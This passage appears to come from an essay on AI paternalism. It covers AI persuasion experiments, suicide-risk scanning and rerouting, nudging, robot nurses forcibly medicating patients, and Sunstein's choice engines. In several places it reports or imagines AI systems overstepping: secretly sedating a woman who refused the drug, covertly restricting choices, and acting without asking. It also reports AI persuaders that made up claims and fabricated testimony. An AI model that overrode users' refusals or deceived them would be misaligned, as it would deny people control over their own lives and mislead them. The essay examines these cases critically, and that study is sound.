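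In the first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with their partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did.

| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
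| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practice against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, conversations with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and those with canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

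The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

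The effects of these single conversations mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. When participants had a new chance to donate, there was no sign of a lasting effect from either kind of conversation. A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its arguments, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

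### Scanning for suicide risk and rerouting people in distress

Some platforms look for users who may be in danger and refer them elsewhere. Koko tested this in August and September 2022 on people aged 18 to 25. According to Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023), when someone used a word such as "depression" or "sewer-slide", a disguised form of "suicide", in a post on Tumblr, Discord or another service, a chatbot asked what they were struggling with. Koko randomly gave those who seemed at risk either the usual advice to call a crisis line or a one-minute online intervention. They did not know they were test subjects, although they had seen terms of service that allowed research use of their data.

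Facebook began scanning posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk in 2017. Its software passes worrying cases to human reviewers, who can show the user sources of help or call the emergency services. Facebook left the European Union out of the launch and said that users elsewhere could not opt out.

In September 2025 OpenAI began rerouting ChatGPT messages that suggested acute distress to a slower reasoning model, instead of the model the user had chosen. ChatGPT would name the model if the user asked, but the user could not turn the rerouting off. OpenAI also began alerting parents when its reviewers saw signs that a teenager might harm themselves, if parent and teenager had both agreed to link their accounts. Since January 2026 California has required operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. The law does not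 let users opt out of detection.

These interventions take different amounts of control from the user. If a phone number appears on her screen, she can ignore it. If the model changes during a conversation, she may be confiding in a system she did not choose. A call to her parents or the police gives them information she may have shared with no other person, and she cannot take it back.

A soft paternalist could defend all three when a crisis has taken away the person's capacity. But a filter that scans words, or even whole conversations, does not assess capacity, whereas English guidance on hiding medicine in food requires a formal assessment first. A woman who types that her sister's suicide still keeps her awake may be able to decide whom she talks to. She might also be in danger. An alarm that cannot distinguish these cases is a reason to ask her a question, but a much weaker reason to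 call her family.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, criticise two common policies for chatbots. The first restricts sensitive conversations for everybody. This takes support away from isolated people, some of whom report that a companion chatbot eased their suicidal thoughts, and may push them towards less supervised systems. The second places stricter limits on listed groups, such as older people or those with a psychiatric diagnosis. This labels people who are coping well and misses people outside those groups, such as a man whose marriage ended last week. Xu and colleagues would have chatbots respond to the situation that a conversation reveals, without diagnosing or permanently classifying the user. Their proposal fits the idea that capacity varies from one decision to the next, but it requires the system to keep assessing users' emotional states as they type.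 Users would avoid a fixed label but be monitored more closely. This objection would be much weaker if they had agreed to the monitoring beforehand and chosen whom the company may contact.

The companies' decisions will affect many people. KFF Health News reports a second-hand estimate from OpenAI engineers that 5 to 10 percent of ChatGPT's users, then about 800 million, relied on it for mental health support, which would be 40 to 80 million people. Even a low rate of false alarms would mean rerouting many people who were in no danger.

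### Does steering bypass a person's own reasons?

Many critics object that these techniques bypass a person's reasoning when they should engage it. In Yeung's account, someone chooses autonomously when she can explain the choice by reasons she has identified and endorsed. A customer who orders the salad because it was listed first on the screen cannot explain her choice this way, since the salad's position is not a reason to eat it.

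Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, sets out two conditions for autonomy. A person must be able to act for considerations that really count in favour of an action, and her reasons for acting must fit her wider commitments and plans. For example, a student who means to revise for an exam might watch short videos until midnight instead. She has a reason to watch each video, because it is funny, but those reasons are unconnected to the exam she cares about.

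Graff thinks "manipulation" is the wrong word for most of this, because manipulation requires a manipulative intention or attitude. Perhaps nobody at the video company wants the student to fail, and the software has learned which clip keeps people watching. An objection based on autonomy still applies in that case, so it suits automated systems better than an objection based on bad intentions.

The bypassing objection works less well against persuasive chatbots. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI gave participants arguments, and they rated these as stronger when it could write at full length, which suggests that it influenced them through reasons. However, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. Someone who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has used her own judgement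 on false evidence. The same is true of a Reddit user who gave weight to a rape victim's testimony that software had made up, and in that case the researchers had deceived her. "Bypassing" fairly describes rankings and defaults, but the more serious charge against chatbots is often deception.

Defenders of nudging reply that any way of presenting options influences people. Someone has to decide which dish comes first in a cafeteria and how a news feed is ordered. Yeung agrees that nobody chooses outside a context, and that other people constantly narrow our options without wronging us, for example by taking the last seat at a bar. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that screens have no influence on their users.

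Choices have to be presented in some way, but that does not justify any particular influence. A cafeteria manager must arrange the food somehow, but does not have to watch each customer and rearrange the counter until she picks the salad. A feed could show posts by date, or let the user choose the order. The need for some order does not excuse a company for selecting the one that best serves its own target, or for hiding that target.

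Telling people how they are being steered would remove the secrecy. Yeung imagines a cafeteria sign explaining that the manager has displayed the healthier dishes more prominently to make customers more likely to choose them. The sign might weaken the nudge, which would mean that the nudge had worked partly because customers didn't know about it. Jacobs would count an influence as acceptable persuasion only if the person knows about it and how it works, and if it leaves her options open and serves her own goals. The meal app could meet that standard for a customer who signed up to eat better and read a plain account of what the app does, but not for someone who only wanted dinner.

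Knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Knowledge Isn’t Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people respond socially to lifelike robots even when they know the robots have no feelings, and that this makes informed consent difficult. Much of their evidence concerns robots in the same room as people, which tend to provoke stronger reactions than on-screen characters. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

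But people can consent to an influence that still works on them when they know about it. Someone who buys a ticket for a sad film expects to cry and still does, but she has consented because she knew what kind of film it was and can walk out. The meal app's customer would also be consenting if she were told at the start that the app steers people towards healthier food, and could switch back to a plain menu at any time.

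## What changes when a machine, not a person, overrides someone

In version 4 of the dispenser, the woman gets a sedative she has refused, though nobody decides that evening to override her. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires someone to act because of a belief about the other person's welfare. A dispenser has no beliefs, so it is unclear who, if anyone, is the paternalist.

### Can a machine be paternalistic?

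Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the machine itself can be the paternalist. The apps in question analyse a user's health data, work out which behaviour would improve her health, and choose how to influence her. Kühler derives four conditions from Dworkin's definition and asks whether such an app can meet them:

1. *It interacts with the user intentionally.* An app has no intentions, but it behaves in a goal-directed way, and Kühler would loosen the definition to allow for that.
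2. *It has a notion of what is good for her.* The app compares her data with a target pattern, so it behaves as if it had such a notion.
3. *It interferes with her liberty or autonomy.* Software in a car could stop the engine from starting when the driver is drunk. A diet app could leave foods out of its suggestions because her data point to an intolerance she doesn't know about.
4. *It does so without her consent.* She chose to install the app, but that general permission need not cover every later influence, least of all those she is unaware of. Kühler compares the app to a friend whom someone has invited to give advice, and who then hides good options from her because he thinks they would do her no good.

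The last two conditions are easy to accept, and the fourth describes version 2 of the dispenser well. The first two are harder to accept, because a thermostat also behaves as if it had a goal. Unlike a thermostat, Kühler's apps choose their own means, but he grants that the measurable idea of health they use comes from the programmers.

On the rival view, the paternalists are the people who design and deploy the app. A reviewer of Kühler's article suggested that if a health insurer compels patients to use an app, the insurer is the paternalist. Kühler replies that when parents tell an older child to watch a younger one, the older child becomes a paternalist, even if the parents ultimately are too. He adds that an app might be part of every user's default set-up, with no insurer involved.

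Neither reply settles the matter. The older child counts as a paternalist because she has her own view of what is good for her brother, could refuse the job, and can be told off afterwards. An app has none of these features, so the comparison is circular. And if the app is part of a default set-up, somebody chose the default. The app may be more like a time lock on a biscuit tin, where the paternalist is the parent who put the lock there.

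Unlike a lock, an app can select interventions that its designers never thought of. Some philosophers say that such systems create a responsibility gap, in which no human seems responsible for what the machine did. Kühler treats this apparent gap as support for regarding the app as an agent. But a company that cannot foresee what its product will do to a customer has still chosen to sell it, and can answer for that choice.

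In practice, responsibility is hard to assign because many people each control a small part of the system. One firm makes the dispenser's sensors, another writes the software, a clinic sets the limits and a relative fills the cartridge. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Parks, who writes about care by mixed teams of humans and AI systems, responds by mapping legal responsibility along the whole chain of care. That approach can divide responsibility among several people without assigning any to the machine.

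Fox (2019) points out that which actions count as paternalistic depends on why the category is worth having. If the woman wants a word for what happened to her, "paternalistic" describes the dispenser's behaviour well enough, since she lost the same choice for the same supposed benefit as if a nurse had drugged her. If she wants to know who must justify it, apologise or pay compensation, she needs the name of a person or an organisation. Kühler accepts part of this, because he says an app cannot justify its own idea of health, as it is not a person who can debate reasons.

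### What is wrong with an override that has no motive behind it

If a machine has no motives, whatever makes paternalism wrong may be missing when the machine overrides someone. Whether it is missing depends on what makes paternalism wrong.

Loss of liberty explains why a driver is frustrated when an automated system stops her car from starting, but not why she has a complaint against anyone. Cholbi (2016) finds in some of Mill's remarks a "liberty view", on which paternalism targets a person's capacity to act as she desires. The system reduces that capacity, whatever anyone thinks of her. But a flat battery also stops her from driving, and then nobody has wronged her. To distinguish the override from the breakdown, we have to add that somebody set up the car to stop her for her own good.

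The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is wrong because it involves an insulting judgement. The paternalist treats her own judgement as better than another adult's on a matter that is his to decide, and so fails to treat him as an equal. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* includes a similar idea in its definition of paternalism, by which A acts paternalistically towards B only if A takes over a matter within B's legitimate sphere, out of distrust of B's agency and concern for B's good.

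A dispenser doesn't distrust anyone or feel superior, so any insult has to come from its designers. They have never met the woman, and may hold only a general opinion that people who refuse sedatives often choose badly. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues, against Quong, that such distance gives state paternalism an advantage over paternalism between individuals. General laws distinguish less between people, which lowers the risk of stigma, although policy-makers may still feel contempt for the citizens they regulate.

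The dispenser's designers share only part of this advantage. Their software also produces an estimate about this woman, using data from her mattress, and the operator has chosen to give that estimate priority over what she says. She could reasonably find this insulting even if no person has ever had a low opinion of her.

An insult can make an override worse, but the override seems wrong even without one. Suppose a condescending nurse used to hide the sedative in the woman's tea, and the hospital replaces the nurse with a dispenser set up by people who respect the woman. She still swallows a drug she has refused, so it is hard to believe that the change has removed most of the wrong.

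The philosopher Jonathan Parry's account handles this case better. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), a summary of his paper of the same title, competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. Anyone who tries to benefit them without adequately consulting their wishes violates this right.

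A person can trespass without feeling contempt. If a man programs his robot mower to cut his neighbour's lawn every week after she has told him not to, he trespasses, even if he admires her and the lawn looks better. Similarly, the dispenser's operator used the woman's sleep as a reason for drugging her without her permission. The wrong does not depend on the machine having a motive, because the operator supplied the reason when choosing the target. On Parry's account, as on the rival to Kühler's view, the complaint is against people.

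In a 2024 talk of the same title, Parry put the idea slightly differently, saying that when a person rejects a beneficial intervention, others may not justify their actions by pointing to the benefits. That fits version 4 better than version 2, where the woman never rejected anything. The 2026 wording, about a failure to consult her will, covers both. It also seems to count against a machine that doses her because it predicts she would agree. Even if the prediction is right, the machine has not asked her, just as a neighbour who correctly predicts that she would lend him her car has not asked for it.

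*Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) objects to theories on which something about a person's situation rules out her own well-being as a reason for interfering with her. Such theories are hard to reconcile with the mainstream view that paternalism is permissible if something outweighs the wrong it does. If the woman has refused all interference, but the dispenser could save her life by delaying her usual drink for one minute, most people would say that saving her life counts for something. But if her refusal rules out that benefit completely, nothing is left to weigh against her right.

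A defender of Parry's account might answer that people may sometimes override property rights, as when a lost hiker breaks into a cabin during a snowstorm. But the hiker's life is at stake, not the owner's, so the example doesn't show how an owner's own good could justify the break-in. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to permit very small interferences that bring very large benefits. It helps the operator in version 4 much less, because that operator secretly drugs a woman every night so that she sleeps better.

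### Scale, constant attention and personal tailoring

Even if a machine's override is the same kind of wrong as a person's, it could be more serious or more common. An automated system is more like a hospital or government office than a single nurse, since these institutions are also large and impersonal and routinely override people.

Laws already act on a large scale, as when a seat-belt law reaches every driver in a country on the same day. But when a hospital tells its nurses to sedate every patient on a ward, one nurse may skip the dose of a patient who is already drowsy, and others may complain to the manager. If ten thousand dispensers run the same software, no nurse is there to question a bad rule before it affects patients. Kühler warns that an app's measurable idea of health may be inappropriate for certain groups. A biased app could repeat that error with every member of such a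 group until somebody noticed.

Constant attention isn't new, but automation can extend it to far more people. Intensive care units monitor patients around the clock and care homes look after some residents for years, but both are expensive. A family doctor who disapproves of a patient's drinking can bring it up twice a year, because other patients need the doctor's time too. This shortage of time has unintentionally protected people from a good deal of paternalism. An app with a sensor needs very little staff time, so an operator can manage people whom no doctor would have had time to manage.

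Good nurses already tailor what they do, for instance by learning which patient will take a tablet with jam. Ten years of data about someone can help a system tailor an intervention to her and make it more likely to work, but they don't give the operator a better claim to override her. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, consider six reasons why paternalism might be less wrong between family members or friends, including close knowledge of the person, and find that none of them succeeds. By the same reasoning, an operator gains no extra permission to override someone from ten years of sensor data, just as a husband gains none from forty years of marriage.

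Tailoring also creates a problem that a general rule avoids. *Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) argues that some policies are disrespectful because they selectively neglect or deny people's moral power over their own good, even if those people benefit. Suppose the operator overrides refusals only from women over 80, because they fall most often. A woman of 82 could complain that a man of 60 may refuse the same sedative. The operator could remove her complaint by overriding the man too, but then he would lose his choice for very little benefit. This seems to be an example of the dilemma that the article finds when social groups face different risks.

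Software can reach millions of people and adjust to each one, a combination that used to be impossible. A nurse knows her patients well but has only one ward, and a ministry that reaches millions knows little about any of them. Of all the ways automated management differs from ordinary paternalism, this comes closest to a difference in kind.

### Restrictions that people do not notice

Care homes already hide medicine in food, but at least one member of staff knows about it and can object, write it down or tell a relative. When software conceals something, possibly nobody knows. If a diet app stops suggesting dishes with nuts to one user, she sees an ordinary list of recipes, and the company may never learn that the app treated her differently.

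People who don't notice a restriction can't push back against it. Psychologists call the resistance people show when something limits their freedom "reactance". *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, a preprint, describes an online experiment in which 137 people had to buy a T-shirt from a web shop. Depending on the condition, a budget app did nothing, nudged them, imposed a restriction they could reverse, imposed one they could not, or restricted them covertly. Participants gave feedback immediately afterwards, and again after reading about AI-supported decisions and their potential for paternalism.

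The preprint reports evidence of a "reactance deficit": people may find it hard to resist even highly paternalistic systems. But the stakes in the study were very low. Someone who doesn't mind an app limiting her choice of T-shirts might be furious to discover that she had been secretly given a sedative.

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied whether people recognise when an AI assistant oversteps. The 305 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios in which assistants took different amounts of initiative. They broadly accepted soft paternalism, which here seems to mean help that leaves the last step to the user. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, but did not always see such actions as reducing their own autonomy.

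This has at least two interpretations. People may be correct that their autonomy is intact, and resist fully automatic action for other reasons, such as a fear of mistakes. Or they may lose a decision without thinking of it as a loss of autonomy, because the decision was small and the assistant saved them trouble. On the second interpretation, a company cannot rely on complaints to learn when it has gone too far.

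A companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), gave 272 people 23 everyday scenarios and found that they chose partial delegation most often. An example would be a dispenser that proposes a dose and waits for the woman's approval. The result is exploratory, but it suggests that many people want a machine's help without giving up the final say.

### Opaque reasons and nobody to plead with

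Designers can publish and defend an app's definition of health, but according to Kühler, why the app influenced a particular user in a particular way will probably remain opaque. This is a problem for soft paternalism. If an app detects a likely food intolerance and tells the user, she can get a test. If it can only alter her shopping list without explaining why, her choices are no better informed than before. Kühler fears that blind trust in such apps will infantilise people.

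Doctors' decisions can be opaque too. An experienced doctor sometimes acts on a hunch, and a patient who hears that a drug "works" may not realise that the trial measured a blood value rather than how long people lived. The patient can at least ask what the doctor meant, and a second doctor can check the answer. Chatbots can now also give a fluent explanation on request, but it may not describe what determined the dose. Opacity by itself seems to be only a difference of degree between machines and doctors, since a doctor's account of a hunch can also be wrong.

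People who might face such a machine worry more about whether they could argue with it. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, reports interviews from 2017 and 2018 with 30 residents of nine care homes in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97. The interviewer read each resident a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost autonomy, and many were so absorbed in that loss that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

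When the interviewer asked how they would feel about a human nurse, the residents disagreed. Some thought a human would be worse because she would be violating the patient's autonomy deliberately, which is close to the insult account. Many others said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

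About two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but insisted it was not the robot. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that this may be why the robot is so unnerving, since it is hard to trust or negotiate with something that cannot be responsible for what it does.

A clerk with no discretion can be as unyielding as a machine, but the clerk can still pass a complaint to a manager. A nurse who forces a tablet on a frightened man has to look at him while she does it, and some nurses will then stop. A robot could also pass on complaints if its operator built a way for it to do so and paid someone to answer them. The residents' fear would then lose much of its basis. If the robot merely talked politely while giving the injection, the patient would be no better off than someone arguing with the clerk.

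### Robot nurses who medicate a patient against their will

Laakasuo and colleagues followed the interviews with four experiments, in which participants read a story set in 2035. A patient refuses medicine, and a doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was necessary, morally right or inhumane.

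| Participants | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored for forcing the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 268 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| 500 people online | Whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.7 on average |

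The paper gives a figure of 1.44 for the last experiment. Judging by its test statistic, this is the sum of the gaps under the human doctor and the AI doctor, so the average gap would be about half that.

In all four experiments, two with library samples and two with online samples, participants judged the robot nurse more harshly than the human nurse for forcing the medicine on the patient. Their judgements did not differ consistently when the nurse respected the refusal, so they were not simply rating the robot lower for being a robot. The consistency across samples is reassuring, although the difference was moderate, at less than one point on a seven-point scale.

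In the story, a nurse who respects the patient also disobeys the doctor, so we cannot separate people's reactions to the two. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may just prefer robots that can question orders. The nurse also has reason to think the medicine is unnecessary, so we can infer little from the experiments about cases in which the patient would die without it. People might then forgive a robot for overriding the patient, or might still want a human to do it.

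The result is also a problem for the insult account, at least as a description of how people think. On average, people were less lenient with a robot than with a person. They should have been more lenient if their main objection was to one person's low opinion of another, since a robot has no opinions.

Later experiments show that the gap in approval between human and machine decisions depends on the situation. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues reported eight experiments with 5,837 people in total in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Participants approved less of an AI doctor than of a human doctor who made the same decision to withdraw life support. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and also for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator when the patient demanded it. People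 seem to care less about whether a human or an AI performs the act if the patient has asked for it.

In those experiments, people thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain its decisions, which partly accounted for the gap. In the nursing study, describing the robot as competent did not remove the gap, but the findings are compatible because readers may not have fully believed that description. If these explanations hold up, some of the hostility to machines could fade as people see them work reliably, whether or not anyone has asked the patients for consent.

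### What surveys can and cannot establish

Surveys and experiments can show which systems people will tolerate, what they fail to notice, and which features of a case change their minds. They can also test factual claims in a moral argument, such as the claim that people feel more insulted by a nurse than by a machine. But an act isn't wrong just because most people disapprove of it, and one result in the nursing study illustrates why.

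In the Helsinki experiment, participants rated the nurse's decision lower if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, whether the nurse had forced the medicine or respected the refusal. The story stated no connection between the illness and what the nurse had done. An unforeseeable illness cannot change whether the nurse acted rightly the day before, so the ratings partly reflected a reaction to bad news. The lower ratings for robots could likewise reflect unfamiliarity, or they could reflect a sound concern about having nobody to appeal to. We can't determine which from the ratings alone.

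Nearly all the participants also judged as outsiders, rating a story about somebody else's drug treatment. The care-home residents were much closer to the patient's position, but there were only 30 of them, and they all heard the version in which the robot used force.

Preferences also vary widely between people. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed on 11 ethical principles. Overall, participants gave most weight to privacy, fairness and transparency, but the weights differed by country and by whether the system was for medicine, finance or education. The largest group, 47 percent of participants, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility.

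A company could use these results to decide what its dispenser should explain on the first screen in each country. The results would not entitle the company to drug a German patient who has refused, even if most Germans in the sample would have accepted the drug, because other people's answers are not her consent.

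## Whether better outcomes can justify acting without consent

An operator can admit that nobody consented and still argue that people ended up better off. The argument is that people often misjudge their own interests, a machine with enough data may judge them better, and the benefit can be large compared with the interference. If these claims are true, anyone who insists on consent has to explain why we should leave people to suffer from their mistakes.

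### The case for correcting people's mistakes

The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, imagines a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like his, because people make gravely harmful choices only through an error in thinking. Information often fails to correct the error. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults smoked despite public education and higher prices, and most of them probably wished they didn't. She would therefore ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory savings and limit how much people can borrow.

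A soft paternalist would also stop the man with the antifreeze, because he doesn't know what he is drinking, but a smoker has usually read the warning on the packet. Conly replies that people can "sort of know" a fact without appreciating what it means for them, and that no clear line separates the informed from the uninformed. This seems true of many smokers. But if a choice is uninformed whenever the person doesn't imagine the bad outcome vividly enough, hardly anyone who takes up skiing or opens a restaurant makes an informed choice.

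Conly relies on laws, while Cass Sunstein, in *Brave new world?* (2025), proposes software he calls "choice engines", which use information about a person to recommend what she should choose, such as a car, a fridge or a pension plan. He is most interested in engines that use AI and that the law authorises or requires. He hopes they will correct mistakes such as present bias, the habit of giving too little weight to one's own future. A 2024 preprint of the article cites a study of car buyers who would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that saved them a dollar in later fuel costs. Other studies he cites find that buyers respond closely to petrol prices, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

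Sunstein also thinks AI could aim help at the people who need it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can make people without self-control problems drink less, but they have a much smaller effect on people with such problems. The average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see the warnings. Software that could identify people who are struggling could warn only them, which a ministry cannot do with one label for the whole country.

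### How much choice each proposal leaves

Sunstein's choice engines range from a simple menu to something close to an order. The first four rows of the table below apply his descriptions to an employee choosing a pension plan.

| Proposal | What the person can still choose |
|---|---|
| Engine that offers a menu | Any plan on the menu |
| Engine that recommends a plan or enrols her in one by default | Any other plan, if she ignores the advice or opts out |
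| Moderately paternalistic engine | Any other plan, after warnings, "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks |
| Highly paternalistic engine | Only the plan the engine judges best for her, or others with extreme difficulty |
| Conly's ban on a product | Anything except that product, which nobody may sell |

A highly paternalistic engine can leave a person with less choice than Conly's laws. A ban on cigarettes takes one product away from everyone, and smokers can spend their money on anything else. The engine could leave one employee with a single pension plan and a colleague with a different one. But the number of options left may not be the best way to compare the two. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that a more coercive act can be a less objectionable form of paternalism.

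Sunstein wants engines to preserve a lot of freedom because people care about different things. But he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which may give way if present bias is widespread and the losses are large. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, adds that the argument for coercion is stronger when all or most people make the same mistake. When people differ, nudges often do better, and if they are also well informed and unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone.

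Tuzet (2025) argues that nudges are, with some qualifications, compatible with Mill's harm principle, because they do not forbid any choice. But being free to refuse something is not the same as consenting to it. A woman who asks a chatbot which car to buy has invited its advice, but if her employer enrols her in a pension plan picked by software and she never opens the letter, she has not agreed to the plan, although she was free to leave it.

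Conly wants elected governments to make paternalistic laws, but she does not think her view supports autocracy. She argues that everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning, so those weaknesses give no group a claim to power over the rest. This argument would fail if a machine reasoned better than everyone else, because its operator could then claim access to better reasoning than any human group has. At present that claim would be premature, since Sunstein cites evidence that language models show some human biases too.

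### Does personal data answer Mill?

Mill argued that each person is the one most interested in her own well-being, and that she has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) emphasises this argument as a foundation of the liberal case for free choice. If that case rests only on what the individual knows, a system with more information about her than she has would weaken it.

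In a review of Conly's *Against Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin points out that Mill said each person cares most about her own well-being and knows her own feelings and circumstances best, but never said that people are the best judges of their own interests. Mill may also have assumed that people are best at choosing the means to their ends, but Dworkin agrees with Conly that they are not.

Personal data weaken the claim about circumstances the most. A glucose sensor records a woman's blood sugar at three in the morning, and her bank records how much she spent on taxis last year, though she may not know either figure. A system with such data no longer has to rely on presumptions about people of her age or income.

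Data are a better guide to a person's health than to what she values. Dworkin lists people who knowingly refuse what would be best for their health, including cancer patients who decline chemotherapy to preserve their fertility and a judge who ignored warnings that continuing to work would shorten his life. Software with a cancer patient's scans might predict her survival far better than she can, but the scans don't show how much she wants a child. If the software asks her, it relies on her knowledge, as Mill recommended. It could instead guess from her messages and searches, but she would still be the best person to check the guess.

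Data do not affect Mill's point about interest, because an operator may know a great deal about a customer and still care mainly about selling her something. The operator could use a record of her weaknesses to exploit them just as well as to correct them. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it listed ten techniques, such as showing buyers an even more expensive one first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price.

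Conly instead thinks Mill underestimated inertia, an objection that does not depend on anyone knowing more than the individual. Mill assumed that an unhappy person who is free to change her life will do so, but many people carry on with what is making them miserable. Conly argues that officials can see this more clearly because they are not facing the temptation themselves. This is plausible for cigarettes but less so for the cancer patient, who did not reach her decision through inertia.

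Brendan McCord argues in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that Sunstein leaves out half of Mill's argument. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendations for ten years may lose the ability to tell when to refuse one. McCord cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. Conly predicts the opposite, following Aristotle's view that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance.

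The students' results count against her prediction, although schoolwork is meant to build a skill, and few people choose a fridge to practise making choices. McCord's worry also applies to people who gladly signed up for an engine, so it is a reason to limit reliance on engines whether or not people consent. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, would say that some people prefer not to make certain choices, and that respecting that preference is not paternalism.

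### Personalised nudging and "soft totalitarianism"

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that nudging through large AI systems could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". If people make most of their decisions with AI, nudges can reach almost any part of life. A centrally controlled system also has a built-in model of how the world works and which actions lead to good results. Its users rarely consider the options the model rules out, so they have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.

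Koralus contrasts this with markets and science, in which many people try different things and learn from the results. A default pension plan might suit most employees today. If the economy changes and it no longer does, people who have never had to think about pensions will be slow to notice. He therefore wants to know how a nudge affects people's ability to adapt, as well as whether it leads them to the right option now.

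He also objects to the personalisation that Sunstein recommends. People can complain together about a warning that appears on every bottle, but they lack that shared experience if one customer sees the warning and her neighbour doesn't. He thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. An auditor could restore some accountability by comparing what the system shows to different users, but the public would then depend on the auditor to spot a problem.

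"Totalitarianism" is a strong word for advice that people can ignore. Koralus mentions research that finds no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. If that research is right, nudges threaten freedom less than he fears, but they also cannot produce the massive benefits Sunstein hopes for. The accountability objection is stronger, because a company or government should be able to explain what it is trying to do to people even when it fails.

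Koralus asks whom the system acts for. Few people would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they wanted a soda. If an assistant does this, somebody other than its user probably decided that it should. Koralus prefers AI that asks questions and helps people examine their own reasons.

### Who decides what makes a life go better?

Conly and Sunstein would both let people choose their own goals. Sunstein and Thaler say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Conly would force people to use better means to ends they already have, which a 2014 review of *Against Autonomy* calls "means-only paternalism". Anyone applying either test has to separate a person's mistakes from her preferences. Some antipaternalists, Sunstein reports, reply that people who eat brownies may simply like them.

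The estimated benefits of a policy can depend heavily on whether people's choices are mistakes or reflect what they prefer. Under President Obama, the US Department of Transportation estimated that fuel economy standards would bring benefits of $633 billion over 15 years. Of this, $529 billion was money that drivers would save, mainly on fuel. The standard economic objection, which Sunstein sets out, is that buyers could already have had these savings by choosing more efficient cars. Perhaps they preferred faster or better-looking ones. If so, the savings cannot simply count as a gain, and the estimate is far too high. The officials needed to know whether drivers were making a mistake, which they could not determine from the fuel figures alone.

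According to McCord, a choice engine would end up making this judgement itself. It steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, and someone has to define that ideal chooser. After years of following the engine's recommendations, a user might come to want what it suggests. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that the engine had been right about her from the start.

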